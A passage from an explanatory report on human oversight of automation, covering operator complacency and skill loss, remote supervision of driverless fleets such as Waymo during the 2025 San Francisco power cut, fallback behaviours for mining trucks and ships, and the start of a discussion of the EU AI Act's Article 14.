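Rotation does less to prevent complacency, because a fresh operator who trusts the optimiser may check it no more than a tired one. Managers could look for signs of complacency in the decision log, such as an operator's average review time falling from forty seconds to eight while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, but warn that it is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever managers measure. If managers require forty seconds per review, operators can just wait before pressing the button. A fall in review time may also mean that the operator has become better at the job, so managers have reason to give that operator some test faults, or ask what they now check, before concluding that the operator has stopped looking.

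## How operators lose the skill to take over

An operator who is rested, attentive and suspicious of the optimiser may still be unable to run the furnace without it, because skill fades over months and years without practice. A break or a loud alarm can restore attention that slips during a shift, but an alarm can't restore lost skill. Lost skill is also harder to detect than inattention. Test faults show whether an operator is paying attention, but if the operator never takes the controls, the decision log contains no evidence of how well they would manage.

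### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to cause this loss and also makes it matter more. Her argument mainly concerns process plants:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and has to watch the machine.
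2. The routine work had also been the operator's practice. Without it, operators lose their fine judgement of how far and when to move a control. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
3. The operator no longer has an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such chance.
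4. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but has less skill and a heavier workload.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

A practised furnace operator might lower the outlet temperature with one or two movements of the fuel valve and then wait. An operator who is out of practice closes the valve too far, then reopens it when the temperature drops too low, so the temperature swings up and down. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the furnace or from their own corrections.

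Automatic control can also hide a fault until there is little time to respond. If deposits build up in a furnace's tubes, the controller opens the fuel valve slightly further each week to keep the outlet at 360 °C. The operator may notice nothing until the valve is fully open, and then has to take over a furnace with no spare heating capacity.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. The studies she cites found that experienced process operators made smoother changes than inexperienced ones. She inferred that an experienced operator who only watches for years becomes inexperienced again. Later research has tested that inference most directly on pilots.

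### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers tested hand-flying separately from the thinking that manual flight requires.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. Only two of them said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments. They missed seven of 48 speed targets, compared with four on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

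The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio equipment. Most of the serious errors came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally tracked for them.

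The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified them. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When one altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them did so at least four times.

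These results match a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated. Casner and colleagues tested each of their 16 pilots only once, so they could not measure how good the pilots had been before they relied on automation. But all 16 reported thorough early training in beacon navigation, so they probably had forgotten skills they once had. The test was also harsher than a normal flight because the copilot was told not to point out mistakes.

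Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. One explanation is that people who follow what the automation is doing keep using their mental skills. But less able pilots may also daydream more, which would produce the same correlation.

Refinery operators may not retain manual control skills as well as pilots retained hand-flying. An aircraft responds to the controls within seconds, while a furnace may take many minutes to settle after a valve moves. Operators controlling a furnace by hand have to predict what it will do, so this skill may be more like the ones the pilots had lost.

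### What the automation handed back on Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 also involved false airspeed readings, but the pilots were in cloud and turbulence over the Atlantic at night. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit when ice blocked the speed sensors at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The crew received an aircraft in this state:

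- The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 to 60 knots, and stayed wrong for 29 seconds.
- The engines were producing less thrust than level flight needed, because the crew had just selected a slower cruising speed.
- The flight controls had switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling.
- The screen showed a series of fault messages, but none of them identified the speed readings as the cause.

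The aircraft was still flying normally, close to its upper limits. It needed gentle corrections to keep the wings level and very little change in pitch, but the copilot at the controls made large movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and began to stall. A continuous stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

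BEA's account of these pilots' training suggests that they had never learned this task, rather than forgotten it. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. Neither had trained to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft. The more experienced copilot had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed about six months earlier, but such exercises followed a known script and couldn't reproduce the surprise.

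He had also piloted the outward flight to Rio to meet a requirement for recent experience. He had made only nine landings in six months, so he did lack recent practice, but another long flight on autopilot would have done little to prepare him for this emergency.

The stall warning was also a problem. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system treated the reading as invalid. Later, when the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then raised the nose. Other crews who had experienced similar failures in their speed readings had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, although they did not lose control. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but so might a warning that didn't restart when the copilot lowered the nose.

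### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of doctors comes closer to measuring the same people before and after automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video screen. The date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

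Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline, and questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial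 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant. The software might have made them less careful in every examination, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both figures.

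A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed, a difference well within chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect of switching between examinations with and without AI.

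The Polish study may show a different problem from the one Bainbridge described. The doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had hardly stopped practising. They may have become used to the software's help and looked less carefully when it was off. Finding growths in routine patients is also unlike taking over a failing furnace once in several years. The study is a reasonable warning that performance can change soon after AI arrives, but it is poor evidence of how much skill a plant operator loses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had weakened doctors' unaided performance.

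### What is known from plants, ships and grids

There are few direct measurements of skill loss in plants, ships, railways and grid control rooms. Accidents and emergencies offer some evidence, but lost skill is hard to separate from poor training, tiredness and bad equipment.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers while operators were restarting a unit. Start-ups are difficult, and they are rare because refinery units often run for years between planned shutdowns. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and that operators had no simulator on which to practise start-ups and upsets. The accident supports Bainbridge's point that people need practice at what they seldom do, but it doesn't show that automation had eroded a skill the operators once had.

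The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite antenna came loose and the navigation system began estimating the ship's position. The officers relied on the incorrect estimates for more than a day. They had other ways to check the position but did not use them properly, so the case is a better example of complacency than of lost skill.

In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff travelled to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The blackout would have lasted longer if staff had forgotten how to do this. The case does not show how often they must practise to keep the skill.

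### How industries keep skills alive

Companies can maintain operators' manual skills through practice in normal operation or on a simulator. Pilots, for example, can switch off the autopilot on a quiet flight in good weather. The FAA has encouraged airlines to allow this since 2013. In July that year, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco, and three people died. The NTSB found that the airline had not encouraged manual flying in normal service, and recommended more of it.

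Flying by hand on an ordinary flight gives no practice with rare failures, so since 2019 US rules have required airline pilots to practise stalls, unreliable airspeed and other emergencies in a simulator. The FAA estimated that the full set of training rules would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million and produce nearly twice as much in benefits. The benefit estimate depends on how many accidents the training prevents, which nobody can observe directly.

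Reactor operators face the most formal requirements. The US rule 10 CFR 55.59 requires them to complete a requalification programme, including a written examination, at least every two years and to pass an operating test every year. As part of the programme, they must carry out a list of tasks at the controls, some of them every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant. They can use a simulator for any tasks they don't perform at the plant. A separate rule requires them to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on duty under supervision before returning to the job alone.

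Requalification training takes a lot of staff time. A plant with six crews that always keeps one in training spends a sixth of its operators' hours on it. Every licensed operator has to requalify, so there is no untrained group for comparison, which makes it hard to say how many accidents the programme prevents. It does at least let plants find out before an emergency which operators can no longer do the job.

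Evidence from pilots suggests that the kind of practice matters. In Casner and colleagues' study, seven pilots said their regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the researchers suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. BEA likewise criticised simulator sessions in which pilots more or less knew what would go wrong. Instructors can vary the fault, its timing and its first symptom so that trainees have to diagnose the problem. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

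For process plants, she suggested letting the operator control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some metro systems do something similar by having drivers of automatic trains make regular trips by hand. At the furnace, suppose an operator working by hand stays at a cautious 210 tonnes an hour instead of the optimiser's 225. Using the production manager's weight for tube wear from the earlier example, this costs $625 − $400 = $225 an hour. With three shifts a day, an hour in every shift would cost

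3 × 365 × $225 ≈ $246,000 a year.

If each of four operators did an hour a week instead, the cost would be

4 × 52 × $225 ≈ $47,000 a year.

The cheaper schedule may be enough, but nobody seems to have measured how much manual running a furnace operator needs. Manual running adds some risk of mistakes, so the company should schedule it for a stable period and leave the safety instrumented system on. Operators would still need a simulator to practise diagnosing faults, because manual running mainly exercises normal control. The simulator doesn't have to be expensive for every purpose. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

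### Operators who never ran the plant by hand

Refresher training is meant for operators who have already learned the skill. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. A plant's early record can therefore be misleading. Suppose a refinery has 40 operators who all once ran the furnace by hand, and four retire each year. After five years, half the experienced operators remain, and most shifts probably still have one to help the others. After ten years there are none, although neither the optimiser nor the written procedures have changed.

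Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying applies to pilots who first mastered it, and might not hold if airlines reduced early training. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about people who learn a task with AI agents and never develop the skill to judge the agents.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives some idea of whether people learn from working with AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. The improvement from before to after almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. Still, a trainee's good results with the software are weak evidence of what they can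 do alone.

A refinery could have new operators run the furnace by hand, first on a simulator and then under supervision, before they use the optimiser. The operators could also predict the effect of each change before making it, then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. This training takes up experienced colleagues' time and means new operators start working alone later. It is much easier to arrange while those colleagues still work there.

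### Which manual skills are worth keeping

Keeping every old skill would waste time that operators could spend on more useful training. Few people would want a refinery operator to practise calculations that a computer does reliably, or an elevator attendant to keep stopping the car level with the floor by hand. Other skills become useless because the machine works too fast for anyone to replace it. Bainbridge accepted this, and wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap.

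A skill is worth keeping if the automation could plausibly fail, a person would have time to help, and stopping the operation would be dangerous or very costly. Changing threats can also make a skill that looked obsolete useful again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation.

The furnace is in a safe state with the fuel off, so an owner could reasonably decide that operators no longer need to be able to hold its temperature by hand for hours. They would still need to recognise when to shut it down and understand why two thermometers might disagree. Operators also need this knowledge to judge the optimiser's proposals while the automation is running, yet it seems to fade fastest. An owner who decides to stop maintaining operators' manual control skills should record the decision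 and stop relying on those skills in emergency plans and risk calculations.

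## Supervising many machines from a distance

Operators who have kept their skills still need time to use them, and they have less of it when they supervise many machines at once. Mining companies, shipping lines and driverless taxi services want a small team to supervise a large fleet, because a remote driver for every vehicle would save little labour. Several machines can need help at the same moment, so some have to wait. Before helping each one, the operator has to work out where it is and what task it was doing. The operator sees only what the machine's cameras and sensors send over a network, slightly late, and can't walk over to look.

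Remote staff do two main kinds of work. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the link. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself while a person responds to its queries or suggests a route. One person can assist many more vehicles than they can drive.

### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it with a simple formula:

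machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. The number of machines one operator can supervise can be estimated by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one, for the machine the operator is attending to while the others run.

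Suppose a driverless vehicle runs for 49.5 minutes between requests, and each request takes half a minute to answer. One operator could then handle

49.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 100 vehicles.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that requests arrive one at a time and that the operator works every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping operators within that limit would by itself reduce the figure to 70 vehicles.

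The formula also leaves out the time a vehicle waits before anyone attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell add this to the interaction time:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If vehicles wait one minute on average, one operator can handle 49.5 / 1.5 + 1 = 34 of them, about a third of the original estimate. A vehicle may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help or is busy with another one. In the experiment, which used four simulated military drones, including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice accounted for most of the delay. The predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated version, in which operators stepped in only for exceptions.

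Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, rebuilding the context, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two parts take longer when there are more robots to compare and more varied situations to recall. They also found that neglect times measured on robots alone were too long, because people often stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot.

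A high ratio of machines to operators doesn't always mean the machines are capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, the time it can operate without attention, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The ratio also depends on who decides what performance is acceptable. A taxi company might tolerate a car blocking a lane for five minutes, but an ambulance crew stuck behind it would not.

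### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Suppose that 100 of these vehicles share three operators and together send 2 requests a minute. Each request takes one operator half a minute, so the three can clear 6 a minute. They are busy only a third of the time, and most vehicles get an answer at once. A manager looking at these figures might well cut the team to two.

Then a power cut affects the whole area, and requests rise to 20 a minute. The backlog grows by

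20 − 6 = 14 requests a minute.

After five minutes, 70 requests are waiting, and the last vehicle in line will wait almost 12 minutes. Even if the disturbance ends at that point, new requests keep arriving at 2 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 4 a minute and takes another 17.5 minutes to clear. (In practice it would grow somewhat more slowly, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't usually send a second request.)

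The fan-out formula shows the same problem if the owner uses the right neglect time. At 20 requests a minute, each vehicle runs for only 4.5 minutes between requests, so one operator can handle 4.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 10 vehicles, and the fleet would need ten operators just to keep up.

Sharing a team of remote supervisors across a fleet helps when vehicles run into trouble independently, because when one needs help, the others usually don't. It helps much less when the problems have a common cause, such as a power cut, because many vehicles then need help at once. A team that covers several cities can assign more people to the city with the power cut, but vehicles in the other cities may then wait longer.

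Researchers have begun to use queueing theory to calculate staffing. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies it to teams of remote pilots who share many aircraft. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) uses it to find the smallest number of supervisors that meets a chosen level of reliability. These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of how often the machines need help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, but they could not cope with an emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once.

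Operators can sometimes handle several requests at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found this feasible within limits in an experiment on remote help at road works, but the participants were alert and rested. The paper suggests that the limit depends on how long the vehicles can wait and how many missed requests are acceptable.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, relies on remote agents to assist its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents respond to specific requests from a car and do not continuously monitor it, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

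On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Three days later, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but acknowledged that a spike in requests had created a backlog and that delayed answers had added to the congestion.

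Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some signals were dark from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and someone had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

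*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a transit vehicle by 41. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The agency warns that its records probably miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

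The two accounts don't fully agree. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge the company describes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. Thousands of crossings went well, and the trouble grew when requests came faster than people could answer them. Suspending the service did not end the trouble, as most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm. Cars already on the streets still had to return, presumably across more dark junctions. The power cut had also hit Waymo's own facilities,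 so it had disabled both the traffic signals and some of the places where the cars could go.

Nobody outside Waymo can check how understaffed it was. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that Waymo declined at a March hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The worldwide figures Waymo published in February don't show how many agents were available to San Francisco that evening. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven driverless vehicle companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, a rate the queue calculation requires.

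Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. State law gives companies until July 2026 to ensure that emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the earlier example, cutting requests from 20 a minute to 5 would let the same three operators keep up, but it would also remove human review at most junctions with dead signals. Whether that is wise depends on how often agents had been telling cars not to go, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure.

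Faster answers might not have cleared every street either. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars may have had to move first. That is difficult to coordinate if remote staff handle each car separately. San Francisco's agencies want companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in joint exercises.

### Mistakes that more remote staff would not prevent

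A remote worker's wrong answer, even a prompt one, can lead an automated vehicle to make a mistake after it has behaved correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came upon a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

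Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence had contributed to the error. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be dangerous if a person were steering it remotely. The delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for a yes-or-no answer. The agent was in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the error. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, but an agent who has just switched from another car can learn little about the new scene from a yes-or-no question.

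Remote staff can also help after an accident. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

A remote agent who only responds to requests cannot help a car that doesn't send one. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. Another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected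 the problem.

Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

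The department's statement to KQED covers where the cars went but doesn't mention remote staff, so it doesn't show whether any car sent a request for help. If none did, a larger remote team would have made no difference. Someone watching the whole fleet might have noticed the first car enter the closure and kept the next two out, but that is a different job from answering requests. A company that waits for requests relies on its machines to detect their own problems, much as an operator who takes a silent alarm panel to mean that all is well relies on the alarms.

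Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company told KQED that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These are the company's own comparisons, but the difference is large. Keeping such cars off ordinary streets because they stalled in a blackout could lead to more injuries if people drove themselves instead. However, crash rates don't include delays to an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car, and good results on ordinary days are weak evidence of how a much larger fleet would behave after an earthquake.

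### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies have more control over their roads than taxi companies do. In the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, driverless haul trucks carry ore from the diggers to crushers and waste rock to dumps. A loaded truck can weigh more than 500 tonnes. Rio Tinto supervises many of its trucks from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

The software assigns each truck a route and reserves a stretch of road ahead of it. Job titles vary between mines, but a controller typically watches the fleet and deals with trucks that have stopped, while another person updates the digital map of the roads. Field staff drive out to inspect obstacles or recover trucks. A controller who can't tell from a screen whether an object is a boulder or a shadow can send someone to look, which a remote agent for a taxi usually can't do quickly.

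*Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia*, a code of practice that the state's mines department published in 2015, relies heavily on controlling the site. It recommends that companies restrict who enters the area where driverless trucks work, manage the trucks' encounters with crewed vehicles, plan for emergencies and lost communications, and train people for the new roles. The code is guidance, so a company can use another method that is at least as safe.

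A collision in August 2014 showed why control of the site matters. A driverless truck turned across the path of a manned water cart. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late. The state regulator cited poor management of changes to the roads in the control system, and found that the cart's driver had not known the truck's intended path. A controller would have had only seconds to act, too little time to notice and understand the conflict. Better maps and a clearer display in the water cart would have helped more than another person in the control room.

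A single disturbance can also affect many trucks at once. In March 2019, two of BHP's driverless trucks collided at its Jimblebar mine after heavy rain. Rain makes every road in a pit slippery at about the same time, so it can affect a whole fleet, as the power cut did in San Francisco. A mine can at least stop all its trucks until the roads dry without blocking ambulances on public roads.

Rio Tinto reported in 2018 that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since it introduced them in 2008. That is encouraging, and taking drivers out of the pit leaves fewer people there who could be hurt. But the mines' record is poor evidence about the safety of driverless taxis, because a taxi company can't control who enters public roads.

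### Remotely operated ships

A remote operator has more time to react when supervising a ship than when supervising a car. At 12 knots, a ship takes five minutes to cover a nautical mile, so an operator in a control centre on land can often see a conflict developing well in advance. But a satellite link may fail far from shore, and an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to restart an engine or fight a fire.

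The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of ship autonomy. At the first, a crew works with automated systems. At the second, people control the ship from elsewhere but seafarers remain aboard. At the third, the ship is still controlled remotely but nobody is aboard, and at the fourth, the ship's software makes the decisions. Many early projects have kept a crew aboard while testing the technology. In Norway, two electric cargo ferries owned by the grocery distributor ASKO began crossing the Oslo Fjord with crews. The aim was to eventually run both from one control centre on land.

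The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does not yet have a mandatory code for autonomous ships. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee set a timetable for adopting a voluntary code in May 2026, followed by a period for gathering experience. The committee would then adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The group working on the legal questions agreed that every ship must have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be on land but must be able to intervene when necessary.

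That last condition is harder to meet when one master is responsible for several ships. Two ships in open water may need little attention for hours, but both could need it at once if they meet fog in a busy strait. An owner could reduce the risk by scheduling the ships to reach difficult waters at different times, whereas a taxi company can't stagger the effects of a citywide blackout on its cars.

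### What a machine does when nobody answers

Every remotely supervised machine needs a fallback action to take if it can't continue normally and no human responds. The best fallback depends on where the machine is.

| Fallback | Where it works well | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | A haul truck on a closed mine road | In a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance |
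| Pull aside | A car with clear space at the kerb | When the car can't tell what is beside or beneath it |
| Hold course | A ship in open water, for a limited time | Near other ships or the coast, or when the navigation system is at fault |
| Slow down | A truck on a wet road, or a ship that needs more time | With fast traffic behind, or when a ship becomes too slow to steer |

Stopping is a sensible default for a car because a stationary car rarely hits anything. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this reasoning is based on the risk to the car and leaves out the people around it. In one example from Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in March 2026 and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. First responders had to move the car by hand. The paper is a collection of incidents, so it can't show how often stopping does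 harm or how many crashes it prevents.

Pulling over is not always safer than staying put. Tandon and colleagues also list an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was until a person had checked the scene.

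A ship can't stop quickly, and once it has stopped it drifts. In March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a bridge about four minutes later, killing six road workers. The full crew and two pilots aboard could not prevent the collision. For an uncrewed ship in a narrow channel, shutting down the engine could be the worst response to a lost link. It might be safer to keep steering at reduced speed towards a place where the ship can anchor, if its own sensors still work.

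Remote staff may be able to move a machine that has stopped in a bad place. Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo's staff have less control. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 they had never done so outside training. Waymo therefore did not use this power during the December power cut, when it might have helped.

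Remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection to them. Several companies told the senator that their cars usually pull off the road when they can't reach remote staff in time. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Cruise attributed the problem to a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. Each car had followed a cautious rule that did not account for other cars stopping nearby at the same time.

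An owner can plan for this by making the fallback depend on where the vehicle is. A car could be programmed not to enter a junction or railway crossing unless there is room to leave it, so that a later stop does less harm. If nobody answers within a minute, it could turn into a quiet side street, as long as it hasn't hit anyone. The company could also stop sending cars into an area once the queue of requests passes a set length. In the example of 100 vehicles, a limit of ten waiting requests would take effect in under a minute, while most of the fleet could still move.

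## What the law requires and how oversight can be tested

The company can decide whether to limit waiting requests unless a regulator requires a limit. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but its oversight duties don't apply yet and may never cover the refinery's optimiser. Nuclear and aviation regulators go further in one respect by testing the people who do the overseeing.

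### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, such as a refinery, to implement. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

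The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

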